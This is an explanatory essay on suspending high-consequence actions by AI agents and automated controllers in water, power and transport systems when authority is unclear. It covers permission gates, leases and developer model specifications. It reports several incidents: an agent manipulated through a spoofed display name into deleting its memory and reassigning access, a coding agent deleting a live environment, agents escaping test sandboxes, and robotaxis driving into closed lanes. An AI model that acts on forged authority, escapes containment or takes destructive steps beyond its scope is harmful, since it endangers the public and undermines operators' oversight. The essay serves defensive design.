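# Suspending High-Consequence Machine Actions Until Authority Is Clear: Safety and Continuity in Infrastructure

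## Fail-safe design, fail-operational design and unclear authority

Power grids, gas pipelines, water networks and some vehicle fleets run largely on automatic control. Some of the actions their machines take are high-consequence, such as opening the circuit breaker that feeds a hospital. A mistake could injure people, destroy equipment or interrupt an essential service, and would be hard to undo. A machine should take such an action only with authority, meaning that someone with a recognised right to order or permit the action has done so. The technical ability to act does not establish authority, because a controller may open a breaker for anyone whose command reaches it. When authority is unclear, the machine can suspend that action, or that class of actions, until a person with authority answers. This suspension is called a hold, and the rest of the system may keep running during it.

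Suppose a town's water company uses an AI agent (an AI system that can operate software and equipment as well as give advice) to schedule its pumps. One night, the agent receives an order to shut off the pumps that fill the hilltop reservoir. The order carries the night supervisor's name, but its digital signature fails verification and the supervisor does not answer the phone. The order may be real, perhaps because a laboratory has found contamination at the intake, and continued pumping would then send more contaminated water towards people's taps. But someone may have stolen the supervisor's login, and stopping the pumps would then leave the reservoir empty by morning.

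In this case, a hold suspends the order to shut down the pumps, so they keep running. "When in doubt, stop" is therefore poor advice for the water company, because it could mean stopping the pumps or stopping the order.

### The layers of control

Industrial plants divide control among layers that work at different speeds. The lowest layer consists of regulating loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a pressure, level or temperature, a small controller compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint), and a valve or motor moves to close the gap. The cycle repeats, often several times a second. The next layer is supervisory control, software that collects readings from many loops, displays them on screens and sends new setpoints down. Human operators watch those screens, start and stop equipment and answer alarms.

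The safety system is separate from ordinary control, ideally with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. When a measured condition crosses a limit, the safety system trips the equipment, or shuts it down automatically, regardless of what commands the supervisory software is sending. Engineers keep the two systems separate so that a mistake in ordinary control cannot also disable the protection against it.

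Engineers call the whole arrangement operational technology (OT) and often describe it with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from 0 to 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, used the model in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI fits.

| Level | What is there | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | None directly; the devices supply data for training models |
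| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory control of one process, operators' screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows and for analysing plant data |

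The agencies put predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because such models can produce plausible falsehoods and AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone.

The water company's agent is hard to place in the table. Scheduling seems like level 3 work, or even office work, but the schedule ends as a start or stop command to a pump controller at level 1. The controller carries out the command without checking who sent it, so an agent high in the hierarchy can still move heavy equipment.

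### Where AI sits in 2026

Most AI agents in industry still only monitor equipment and notify operators, according to Krans and Idzikowski (2026) in *Agentic AI in OT*. In their example, an agent detects that a machine's failures depend on the number of cycles it has run rather than the time elapsed, and recommends a different maintenance schedule. An operator reviews the pattern and decides. Both work for a company that builds control systems. They expect autonomy to come slowly, beginning with narrow processes where errors have minor consequences, and consider agents that rewrite control logic in real time without a human a longer-term prospect.

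Grid operators describe their own use in similar terms. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for control-room staff, who still make the decisions. Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and to support operators in real time. Managing operations and supporting operators are different jobs, and a tool can shift from one to the other without anyone formally deciding that it should.

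AI already controls some processes directly. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several of its AI agents were running the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and reward, and are not language models. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant before connecting them to the real one. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, and tied them into the plant's existing control system so that the existing safety functions would still apply. It reported 10 to 15 percent less use of amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and steam, around 5 percent less power use, and significantly less manual intervention by operators. These are the vendor's initial figures, published before a detailed evaluation was complete.

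The drop in manual intervention is a benefit in normal operation, but it also gives operators less practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This matters a good deal for holds, because those same staff must deal with the problem once the system suspends an action.

Lee (2026) gives a more urgent account in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial sites, and so has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. Lee says that owners of grids, factories and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee adds that boards and investors are pressing for speed, which shortens testing. This is compatible with Krans and Idzikowski's description if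 Lee is describing early adopters and they are describing the majority. Lee does not say how many sites are involved.

Regulators do not have a full picture either. New York's regulator opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, 2026). *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) says the utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year and calls the move one of the first of its kind in the country. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service, none of which directly controls equipment such as valves. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists a wider range of uses elsewhere, including real-time load management and, more recently,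 systems of several agents that support decisions.

The broadest recent assessment is *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026 after a year of research. It argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that American operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against its risks. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a cyber security problem they still struggle with. It considers the stakes higher now because a failed control system at a utility may cut off power or water, whereas a failed model at a bank may produce an unneeded fraud alert.

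Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. This is a forecast, but the Fadhili figures point the same way. If it is right, a rule to hold until a human answers will depend on a shrinking number of people. Pendleton and colleagues also note that infrastructure and AI depend on each other. AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so a blackout can shut down an AI system that was helping to manage the grid, or cut it off from the people who could authorise its next step. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards built in now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

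### Safe states and ways of failing

Engineers have more than one established approach to what a machine should do when part of it breaks. All of them depend on the idea of a safe state, a condition of the physical process in which harm is acceptably unlikely for a stated length of time. For example, a stopped train is safe for hours in open country but for much less time in a hot tunnel with the ventilation off.

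In a fail-safe design, a fault puts the system into a safe state, usually by stopping it. The railway signal is the classic example. In a common arrangement, a small current runs through the rails of a section of track and powers a relay, and the signal can show green only while the relay has power. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles short the circuit, the relay loses power and the signal turns red. Most faults, such as a snapped rail, a cut wire or a dead battery, also cut power to the relay, so the signal turns red and the next driver stops.

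An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight when something fails, so its controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that the essential function continues after a fault, at full or reduced performance. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements of the stick into electrical commands to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Several computers do this in parallel, and if one fails the others carry on, possibly without some of the automatic protections. Designers accept the extra weight, expense and testing that this redundancy requires because losing the controls would cause a crash.

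In fail-last design, a device keeps its last position or setting when it loses its command signal. In some control valves, if the signal or the compressed air that moves the valve is lost, a lock-up device traps the remaining air and the valve stays where it is, say 60 percent open. Engineers choose this design where a valve that suddenly closed or opened fully would do more damage than one that stayed put. But fail-last does not lead to a safe state by itself. A valve stuck at 60 percent may match a town's demand at noon but overflow the tank at midnight, when demand is lower.

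One plant can contain all of these designs. The choice for each device depends on the physical process, including the process safety time, which is how long a dangerous deviation takes to cause a harmful event if nothing intervenes.

Most holds resemble fail-last. When the water company's agent suspends the shutdown order, the pumps keep their last setting, and whether that is safe depends on what is in the water. A machine that pauses to ask has "failed safe" only if the state it pauses in is safe and stays safe until the answer comes.

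### A fault and a doubtful order

A fault means that something in the machine is broken, such as a stuck sensor, a severed cable or a crashed program. When authority is unclear, the machine works but its right to act is in doubt. The two conditions call for different responses, but designers understandably tend to use the defaults for faults when authority is unclear.

The simplest reason for giving unclear authority the same default response as a communications failure is that a controller may be unable to tell them apart. A pump controller that has heard nothing from the supervisory layer for thirty seconds cannot tell whether a cable has been cut or a supervisor is still thinking. Many controllers have a timer for this case, and when it runs out the default takes over, whatever the cause of the silence. The default has also already been analysed, tested and perhaps defended to an inspector,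 and few people want to design a new behaviour for a rare case when an approved one is available. In addition, for decades an order was considered valid largely because it came from a locked control room, and plants built on that assumption had little need of a separate response to a doubtful order.

Shutting a machine down completely because an order is in doubt, as if the machine were broken, takes away abilities it could still use. A broken machine should usually lose control because its next action is likely to be wrong too, but a machine with a doubtful order can still read its sensors and steer. While it waits, it could bring the process to a better resting point or carry on with everything except the disputed action.

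Faults are also unintentional, whereas a doubtful order may come from someone who wants the machine to stop. If a plant shuts down whenever a signature fails its check, an attacker who cannot forge a valid order can still shut the plant down by sending an invalid one. A fault ends with a repair, usually after some diagnosis that the machine's owner can plan for, but doubt about authority lasts until the right person answers, and that person may be asleep, out of contact or involved in whatever caused the doubt.

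### Six kinds of unclear authority

The doubt can arise in at least six ways, and they do not all have the same remedy.

1. Lost contact. The machine cannot reach anyone who could grant or renew permission. New equipment can make this more likely: CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. Lee raises a commercial version, in which a supplier's AI application becomes unavailable overnight after a market crash.

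2. Expired permission. An agent has leave to switch a power line out of service until six in the morning, the repair runs late, and at one minute past six the line is half reconnected. The permission was real, and the person who gave it would probably extend it. Stopping at the stroke of six may leave the line in a worse condition than either finishing the job or never starting.

3. Conflicting orders. The control room tells a battery site to keep supplying the grid while a fire crew at the gate tells it to disconnect. Both may have every right to give orders, and checking their identities more carefully will not settle which order takes precedence.

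4. An order outside the granted scope. The sender is genuine but is asking for something beyond what the sender may order or the machine may do. A maintenance planner may move a pump inspection to Thursday and still have no right to open a dam's spillway. Often nobody has drawn the line. Krans and Idzikowski ask what separates an agent's recommendation from an autonomous action, and who owns that boundary, and they observe that engineers on the plant floor are already experimenting with AI tools without clear rules from their organisations.

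5. A possibly forged order. Older control hardware makes forgery easier than it should be. As Krans and Idzikowski explain, its makers designed it for isolated sites, with limited authentication and no encryption. Attackers have been studying the plants, too. Lee reports that a group called KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across American infrastructure, and that another, ELECTRUM, attacked Poland's distributed energy resources, including systems that manage renewable power, in December 2025. Someone who knows how a process runs can write an order that looks routine.

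6. Compromised command. The credentials are valid and the order really comes from the person or organisation in charge, but a criminal is coercing that person, or a hostile power controls the organisation. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of a legal form of this: a supplier based abroad is subject to its own government and may have to follow directions that run against its customer's interests. Better signatures do not help at all here, because the signature is real.

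The last case, a compromised command, is the hardest for any simple rule about holds. In the other five, it is at least sensible to ask the person in charge. Here the attacker may be the one who answers, so holding the action until an answer arrives helps only if someone else can give it.

### When a hold is worth its cost

A machine can go wrong by acting or by failing to act. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, count both errors among the central weaknesses of AI in infrastructure. A hold prevents some wrongful actions but delays some rightful ones, so the aim is to minimize the combined damage from bad orders that go through and good orders that wait. The empirical question is for which actions, for how long, and at which layer a hold reduces that total.

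Sharma and Pursiainen offer a partial answer by matching human oversight to the task. They would let automation act alone within preset limits when it must balance loads within milliseconds or stop an electrical failure from spreading, because people are too slow. In steady operation, automation can run under a supervisor who can interrupt it. Restoring or reconfiguring a service should wait for explicit human approval, because an error could do major harm. In a crisis, humans should set the goals and limits themselves. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for this scheme in a position paper and have not tested it. The scheme also assumes that the person giving approval is reachable and trustworthy, which is in doubt in most of the six cases above.

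The effect of a pause depends on the control layer where it happens. If the water company's agent holds a change to tomorrow's pumping schedule, the lower-level control loops keep regulating to their last setpoints, and the town may not notice for hours. If a pressure controller pauses in the middle of a correction, the pressure may be out of bounds within seconds.

How long a hold can last is harder to determine, because it depends on staff as much as on equipment. Zorz reported in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) that 15 percent of respondents to a survey of industrial sites by the training organisation SANS said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. The survey concerned cyberattacks, which can disable far more than one agent. But where a hold shuts off the automation and leaves the work to staff, their endurance limits how long it can last.

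## How permission is checked, and what AI agents do when it is unclear

Before a machine can hold an action, something has to detect that permission is in doubt. An AI agent may do this itself if its developer has trained it to stop and ask. A separate program, called a permission gate, can also do it by checking each command before it reaches the equipment. The two approaches fail in different ways, so a careful operator would want both.

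### A gate outside the AI

At the water company, the gate would sit between the agent and the pump controllers and hold the only login the controllers accept. The agent could propose any command but could not start or stop a pump by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how agents under test have broken out of the environments meant to contain them, so the agent should also have no way to change the gate's rules or reach the pumps another way.

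Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed design for such a gate in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. They place it at the execution boundary, which they define as the last point where the system can deny an action before it affects the outside world.

The check starts with the action in its final form. Suppose the night supervisor tells the agent to rest the hilltop pumps tonight. The agent turns the request into a plan, then turns the plan into a command to stop pumps 2 and 3 at 01:00 and restart them at 04:00. Wu and colleagues require the gate to judge that command, with every parameter filled in and written in a standard format. Approving the request or the plan is not enough, because the meaning can shift at each stage. If the agent later changes the restart time to 06:00, the command is a new proposal and needs a new decision.

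The gate compares the command with a trusted record of what the supervisor asked for, including which details the agent may decide. If the supervisor said "tonight", the agent may choose the hours, but permission to use "the hilltop pumps" does not cover the pumps at the river intake. The comparison cannot show that the record matches what the supervisor wanted.

The gate must also check who gave the order and what that person is authorized to do. Wu and colleagues use two sets of rules for this. A root policy contains fixed limits, such as a minimum reservoir level, and an operational policy contains rules that managers adjust from week to week. A command must satisfy both. The operational policy can add requirements but cannot loosen the root policy, so a manager cannot remove the minimum level by editing the weekly rules.

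Either policy may require evidence, such as a level reading less than five minutes old or a second signature. The gate classes each item as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence counts towards permission. The other labels help whoever has to resolve the problem. Missing evidence may mean a dead link, while conflicting evidence may mean that two managers need to talk. Most of the six kinds of unclear authority would show up under one of those four labels, but a compromised command might not, since all of its evidence could be valid.

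Wu and colleagues write the whole decision as a function:

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

Here K is the root policy, P the operational policy, I the record of what the person intended, x the exact command, Ev the evidence, Ctx the relevant circumstances and t the time. The function returns a decision d, a reason code r and a derivation π, which is a record of the steps that a separate program can verify. The same inputs must always produce the same result, which in practice rules out leaving the decision to a language model's judgement.

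A favourable decision only allows another component to issue an execution grant, which can be used once, for one command. A grant begins as "issued" and ends permanently as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". At the moment of execution, the gate checks the grant against current conditions before releasing the command.

If the check fails, the gate can refuse the command, which ends the request, or hold it until someone answers. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a longer list of outcomes for business software, including narrowing an action and escalating it to someone else. Narrowing could suit the water company. If the gate cannot confirm an order to stop both pumps for three hours, it might let one pump stop for thirty minutes. That would limit the damage from a false order and give some protection if the order is real. Sure's examples are payments, access rights and server restarts, which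 are easier to narrow than some physical operations, such as opening a circuit breaker, which cannot be done halfway.

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company in Chengdu, built a small version of their design for money transfers. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks gave the specified results. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one process tried to revoke a grant while another tried to use it, and every trial ended in a valid state.

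These tests show that the rules can run as written. Wu and colleagues say the tests do not establish whether the evidence is true, whether the agent has another route to the equipment, or whether the equipment does what the command specifies. The design is also easier to apply to payments than to pumps, because a bank can record the payment and the use of the grant in one step, so that both happen or neither does. A pump station on a radio link may receive the command, stop the pumps and lose contact before it can confirm, leaving the gate with no record of whether they stopped.

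### Approvals that go stale

A command can sit in a queue for seconds or hours after someone approves it, and the reason for the approval may no longer hold by the time it runs. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an example from financial trading. The system approves and queues an order while the agent's authority is at version 41 (Shajari calls each version an epoch). New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version rises to 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved will carry out the order under the old limit. If the order carries its version number, a final checkpoint can detect that 41 is out of date and reject the order. The agent then has to apply again under version 42.

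Nobody edited a policy in this example. In Shajari's scheme, an agent's authority depends on evidence that it can handle the job, and a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)

where X_t is the current state of the system and its surroundings. The evidence must be sound, and it must also fit present conditions. Suppose the water company tested its agent with two working level sensors at the reservoir and, on the strength of the results, let it run the pumps alone. If one sensor fails, the test report is still genuine but no longer describes the reservoir. The agent's authority should shrink, perhaps to recommending schedules for an operator to approve, until someone repairs the sensor. Authority can grow again afterwards, up to a ceiling that the owner has set.

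Shajari tested the scheme with scripted scenarios in simulated trading, where a local gateway rejected stale orders before they reached a simulated broker. Shajari notes that this evidence comes from only one field and that the protection is only as strong as the mechanism that finally commits the action. For the water company, a check in the head office cannot stop a command that has already left and is waiting at a radio mast. Either the last check has to happen at the pump station, or the station has to enforce an expiry time carried by the command.

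The timers that switch a controller to its default when it loses contact often rely on heartbeats, short messages that one device sends to another at fixed intervals to show that it is running. Heartbeats are reliable and use few resources, but they carry no information about permission, so a server under an intruder's control can still send them perfectly.

A time-limited permission, which programmers call a lease, lapses unless someone with authority, or a system acting for that person, renews it. Suppose a pump station holds a 60-second lease and requests renewal every 10 seconds. If the link fails just after a renewal and the supervisor then cancels the permission, the station may keep running for up to a minute. It can also keep running through any break in the link shorter than about 40 seconds. A shorter lease would make cancellation take effect sooner, but more of the ordinary dropouts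 on a radio link would cause a hold. The server has to check that the permission still stands each time it renews the lease, because automatic renewal would show only that the server and the link are working, as a heartbeat signal does.

A lease can expire in the middle of a job, as with the half-reconnected power line. The gate can prevent most such cases if, before permitting the first step, it checks that enough time remains for the whole sequence. Some jobs will still overrun, so engineers need to decide in advance which steps the machine may still take to reach a safe resting point after its permission has run out.

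### Why permission should return slowly

When evidence fluctuates around a threshold, a machine that regains permission as easily as it loses it may switch repeatedly between having permission and not having it. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, calls this "permission flapping" in an essay on autonomous weapons for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) loses its data link and satellite navigation, and its software correctly narrows what it may do. The link then returns for a few seconds. If full permission returns at once, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by jamming it in short bursts, which can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

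Engineers deal with the same problem in thermostats through hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. The heating might come on below 19 degrees and go off above 21, so that it does not keep switching on and off around 20. Oktenli wants a similar asymmetry for permission. The machine should lose permission as soon as a required condition fails, and regain it only after good evidence has persisted for some time, an independent source has confirmed the evidence, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these. A later change in the sensor data or software version should cancel the restored permission.

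One objection is that an enemy could then disable the weapon by jamming it constantly. Oktenli proposes deciding before the mission which abilities the weapon keeps when it lacks permission to attack, such as navigating, tracking a target or returning to a designated area. The essay is an argument without experiments, but the idea applies to infrastructure with one adjustment. A drone that may not fire can often fly home, but a water company still has to supply its town, so the abilities it keeps must include enough pumping to stop the reservoir from running dry.

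### What developers tell their models

A gate can enforce only written rules, and many sites will connect an agent before they have a gate, so the agent's own behavior matters. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, including when permission is unclear.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version published in January 2026, describes something close to a hold. Anthropic tells Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions when working autonomously, because the moment before such an action is usually when a pause for human confirmation is most worth the delay. Since waiting can take a lot of time in long tasks, Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to put the question to a person, to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working productively in the meantime.

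OpenAI puts more weight on agreeing limits beforehand. Under its Model Spec, as revised in September 2025, an agent working on its own should stay within an agreed scope. The scope covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and the accounts and devices it may use. It also includes a shutdown timer, which is a time or condition after which the agent must stop unless someone renews the approval. This timer is a lease given to the model as an instruction. OpenAI also wants its models to favor easily reversed steps and to check with the user before doing something hard to undo.

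The companies also rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then those of the user. Text that the model reads in a file, web page or tool output has no authority by default, so the model should treat an email that appears to come from the boss only as information. Anthropic has a ranking too, and adds that if Claude has strong evidence that the hierarchy itself has failed, for instance because someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it should withdraw its help and become "safely passive and non-participatory". Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist shutdown.

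A chatbot can become passive by no longer helping, but an agent that is already running pumps has no neutral option. If it stops sending commands, the pumps keep their last setting until the reservoir overflows or runs dry. If it switches the pumps off, it takes a drastic action that an intruder may have wanted. If it continues with the last schedule it knows to be genuine, the town keeps its water, but the agent is still working on a system that an intruder may control.

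The agent should probably hand the pumps to a fallback controller (a simpler, well-tested program), alert the operators and then do nothing more. That works only if engineers have already installed such a controller and agreed that handing over counts as being passive. The word "safely" in Anthropic's text allows this reading, but engineers should work out before an intrusion what state the plant can safely be left in. OpenAI's shutdown timer has the same problem, because the pumps may not be in a safe state when the agent stops all activity on schedule.

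Attackers can also exploit passivity. Someone who cannot give the agent orders may still be able to plant convincing signs that its owners have lost control. Anthropic's demand for strong evidence reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Each document describes the behaviour the company is aiming for, and training makes a model more likely to behave that way but does not guarantee it. Neither document applies to controllers that are not language models, such as the reinforcement-learning agents at the Fadhili gas plant.

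### How often agents stop when they should

Most tests of AI agents reward them for continuing a task rather than stopping to check. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls the resulting tendency compliance bias. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same mark as one that checked, while an agent that stops to verify may run out of allotted steps and get nothing. The paper also cites Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. The paper argues that training contributes to the bias too, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident, finished work.

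They propose that an agent should pause when it meets one of three gaps. The examples below apply their scheme to the water company.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A detail that the command requires | An order to stop "the pump" at a station that has three | Ask for that detail |
| Verification | Confirmation of the present state | A stop command that returned no reply | Make one limited check, then proceed or hand over to a person |
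| Authority | Clear approval of this particular high-impact step | A supervisor who approved maintenance but did not mention draining the reservoir | State the consequences and ask for approval |

The pause blocks the next action, keeps the task open and records what was missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want written policy, tied to particular tools, to define which actions count as high-impact. A model that had to infer this from a request's wording could miss the danger in a casually worded request.

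Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the approach in 144 scenarios with seven families of models, using enforcement at run time, which can block an action even when the model would otherwise proceed. It blocked between 87.5 and 91 percent of hazardous actions, so roughly one in ten still went through. In scenarios where the agent did have authority, usability was between 75 and 92 percent, so the safeguard got in the way of legitimate work in 8 to 25 percent of cases. They found that they could adjust the balance between these two errors. Compliance bias took opposite forms in different model families, so settings that work for one model may be wrong for its replacement.

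The evaluation is preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, and 144 scenarios are too few to estimate how often rare failures occur. As a rough comparison, engineers expect even the lowest grade of industrial safety function to fail less than one time in ten when it is needed. The safeguard performed at about that level, and a breaker that feeds a hospital would need a much more reliable one. The result supports using such a safeguard as one layer of protection, with an independent safety system behind it.

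Earlier work that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian review also found agents acting when they should have paused. Ruan and colleagues (2024) gave agents simulated tools in 144 test cases where the user meant no harm but had left out details. The safest agent failed 23.9 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but Rabanser and colleagues (2026) evaluated fourteen models over eighteen months and found that acting without required authorisation, or beyond set limits, was among the most persistent problems even as accuracy rose substantially.

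Researchers have studied excessive caution mostly in chatbots, using harmless questions that models wrongly refuse. A model that refuses too many questions as a chatbot may still delete the wrong file without asking when it works as an agent. An operator choosing a model for a plant needs to know how often it wrongly refuses the plant's own commands and how often it wrongly carries them out, and general benchmarks don't measure either rate.

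### A borrowed name and an inherited permission

Two incidents show how an agent can go wrong when its identity check or its scope is too loose. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, February 2026) describes one of them. Over two weeks, twenty researchers probed AI agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, their own files and the ability to run commands. One researcher changed a Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In a channel the researcher and the agent had already used, the agent noticed that the account's user number was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent accepted the name alone. On the researcher's orders, it deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

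The user number was available in both channels, but the agent compared it with the owner's in one conversation and not in the next. A gate can prevent this kind of lapse by taking the user number from the chat service every time, whatever the agent remembers. It could also have held the deletion for confirmation through another channel, since wiping an agent's memory is hard to undo.

The other incident took place at Amazon. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, not AI error. It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could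 have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region, in mainland China, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Afterwards, Amazon introduced further safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon is right that this was a failure of access control, but the agent also helps explain what happened. Shajari points out that employees may refrain from doing something they are formally permitted to do, out of professional judgement or fear of the consequences. Companies that grant broad permissions have been relying on that restraint, perhaps without noticing. An agent given an engineer's access may not have the engineer's caution. The design that Wu and colleagues propose would not have treated permission to repair a system as permission to delete it, unless the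 person who gave the order had allowed for that.

### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

A driverless taxi gets many of its instructions from cones, road signs and police officers' hand signals, none of which carry a digital signature. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the US road safety regulator about six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones.

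Waymo attributed the May events to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is more instructive for the design of holds. A car may detect the cones correctly and still drive between them because its software ranks the closure below some other concern, a fault that better cameras would not fix.

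Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents, then began updating its software on 16 June and resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. The company also says that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so cars that drive well in general can still be weak at recognising when permission has ended.

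On 6 November, a Waymo car met a police traffic break on Interstate 280, where officers were clearing debris. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back so that crews can work on the empty road ahead. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car settled back into the stopped traffic.

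The car had general permission to use the freeway, but the officers had suspended that permission for everyone behind them. Human drivers infer this from the flashing lights and the weaving, even if they have never seen a traffic break. A gate that compares commands with a stored list of closures would not have detected the suspension. The car needed a broader rule, such as holding its place whenever police vehicles are controlling traffic in a way it does not recognise. Holding would have caused little disruption, because every other car was waiting too.

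California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their operation there an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and cited the traffic break and an incident the day before in which three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department told reporters that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets, while its cars continued to run on California's surface streets. The department will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. The order follows much the same pattern Oktenli recommends for software, since it withdrew permission for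 one class of action at once, left the others in place and made restoring permission depend on evidence.

Waymo cars have also stopped for school buses and then moved again before the buses had turned off their flashing lights or pulled in their stop arms, as the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations behind a new federal inquiry came after that update.

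Another recall, in November 2026, followed a collision at an intersection. The car had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Time limits suit permission to go, which should lapse when the machine loses contact with the person who gave it. But an order to stop should stay in force until someone with authority lifts it or the machine has good evidence that the reason for it no longer applies.

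## What happens to the physical process after a stop

Little happens while a driverless car waits, stopped, behind a police car. But when a gate holds a command or a protective device stops a pump, reactor or loaded train, the equipment still contains the energy and material it contained a moment before, and people go on using what it supplies.

After a furnace's burner goes out, the brick lining stays hot enough to keep heating the oil in the tubes. Gas in a pipeline remains under pressure after the compressors stop, so any leak continues. A chemical mixture that gives off heat keeps reacting after an operator stops the feed, until it uses up the reactants already in the vessel.

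With moving water, the stop itself can be the hazard. When a valve shuts suddenly against the flow, the pressure rises by

Δp = ρ × c × Δv

where ρ is the density of the water, c the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe and Δv the change in the water's speed. For water moving at 1 metre per second, with a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of about 1,000 metres per second, the rise is 1,000,000 pascals, or roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. Engineers call this water hammer, and it can burst pipes. It is the reason water companies close large valves slowly.

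### Process safety time

*Process Safety Time*, from the plant operators' association EEMUA, defines process safety time as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a stricter definition from IEC 61508, the international standard on functional safety, in which the time ends when the protective action has to be complete. Under the stricter definition, a valve that takes 25 seconds to close must start closing at least 25 seconds before the harm would occur.

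Part of the process safety time has usually passed before the safety function reacts. PTQ (2025), a trade magazine for oil refiners, divides that time into the time to trip, which runs from the failure to the trip limit, and the time left for the safety function to work. If a fault would push a vessel past its design pressure in ten minutes, and the pressure reaches the trip limit after seven, the safety function has three minutes to work.

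A hold adds the time needed to settle who has authority. It is safe only if

t(detect) + t(authority) + t(act) < process safety time

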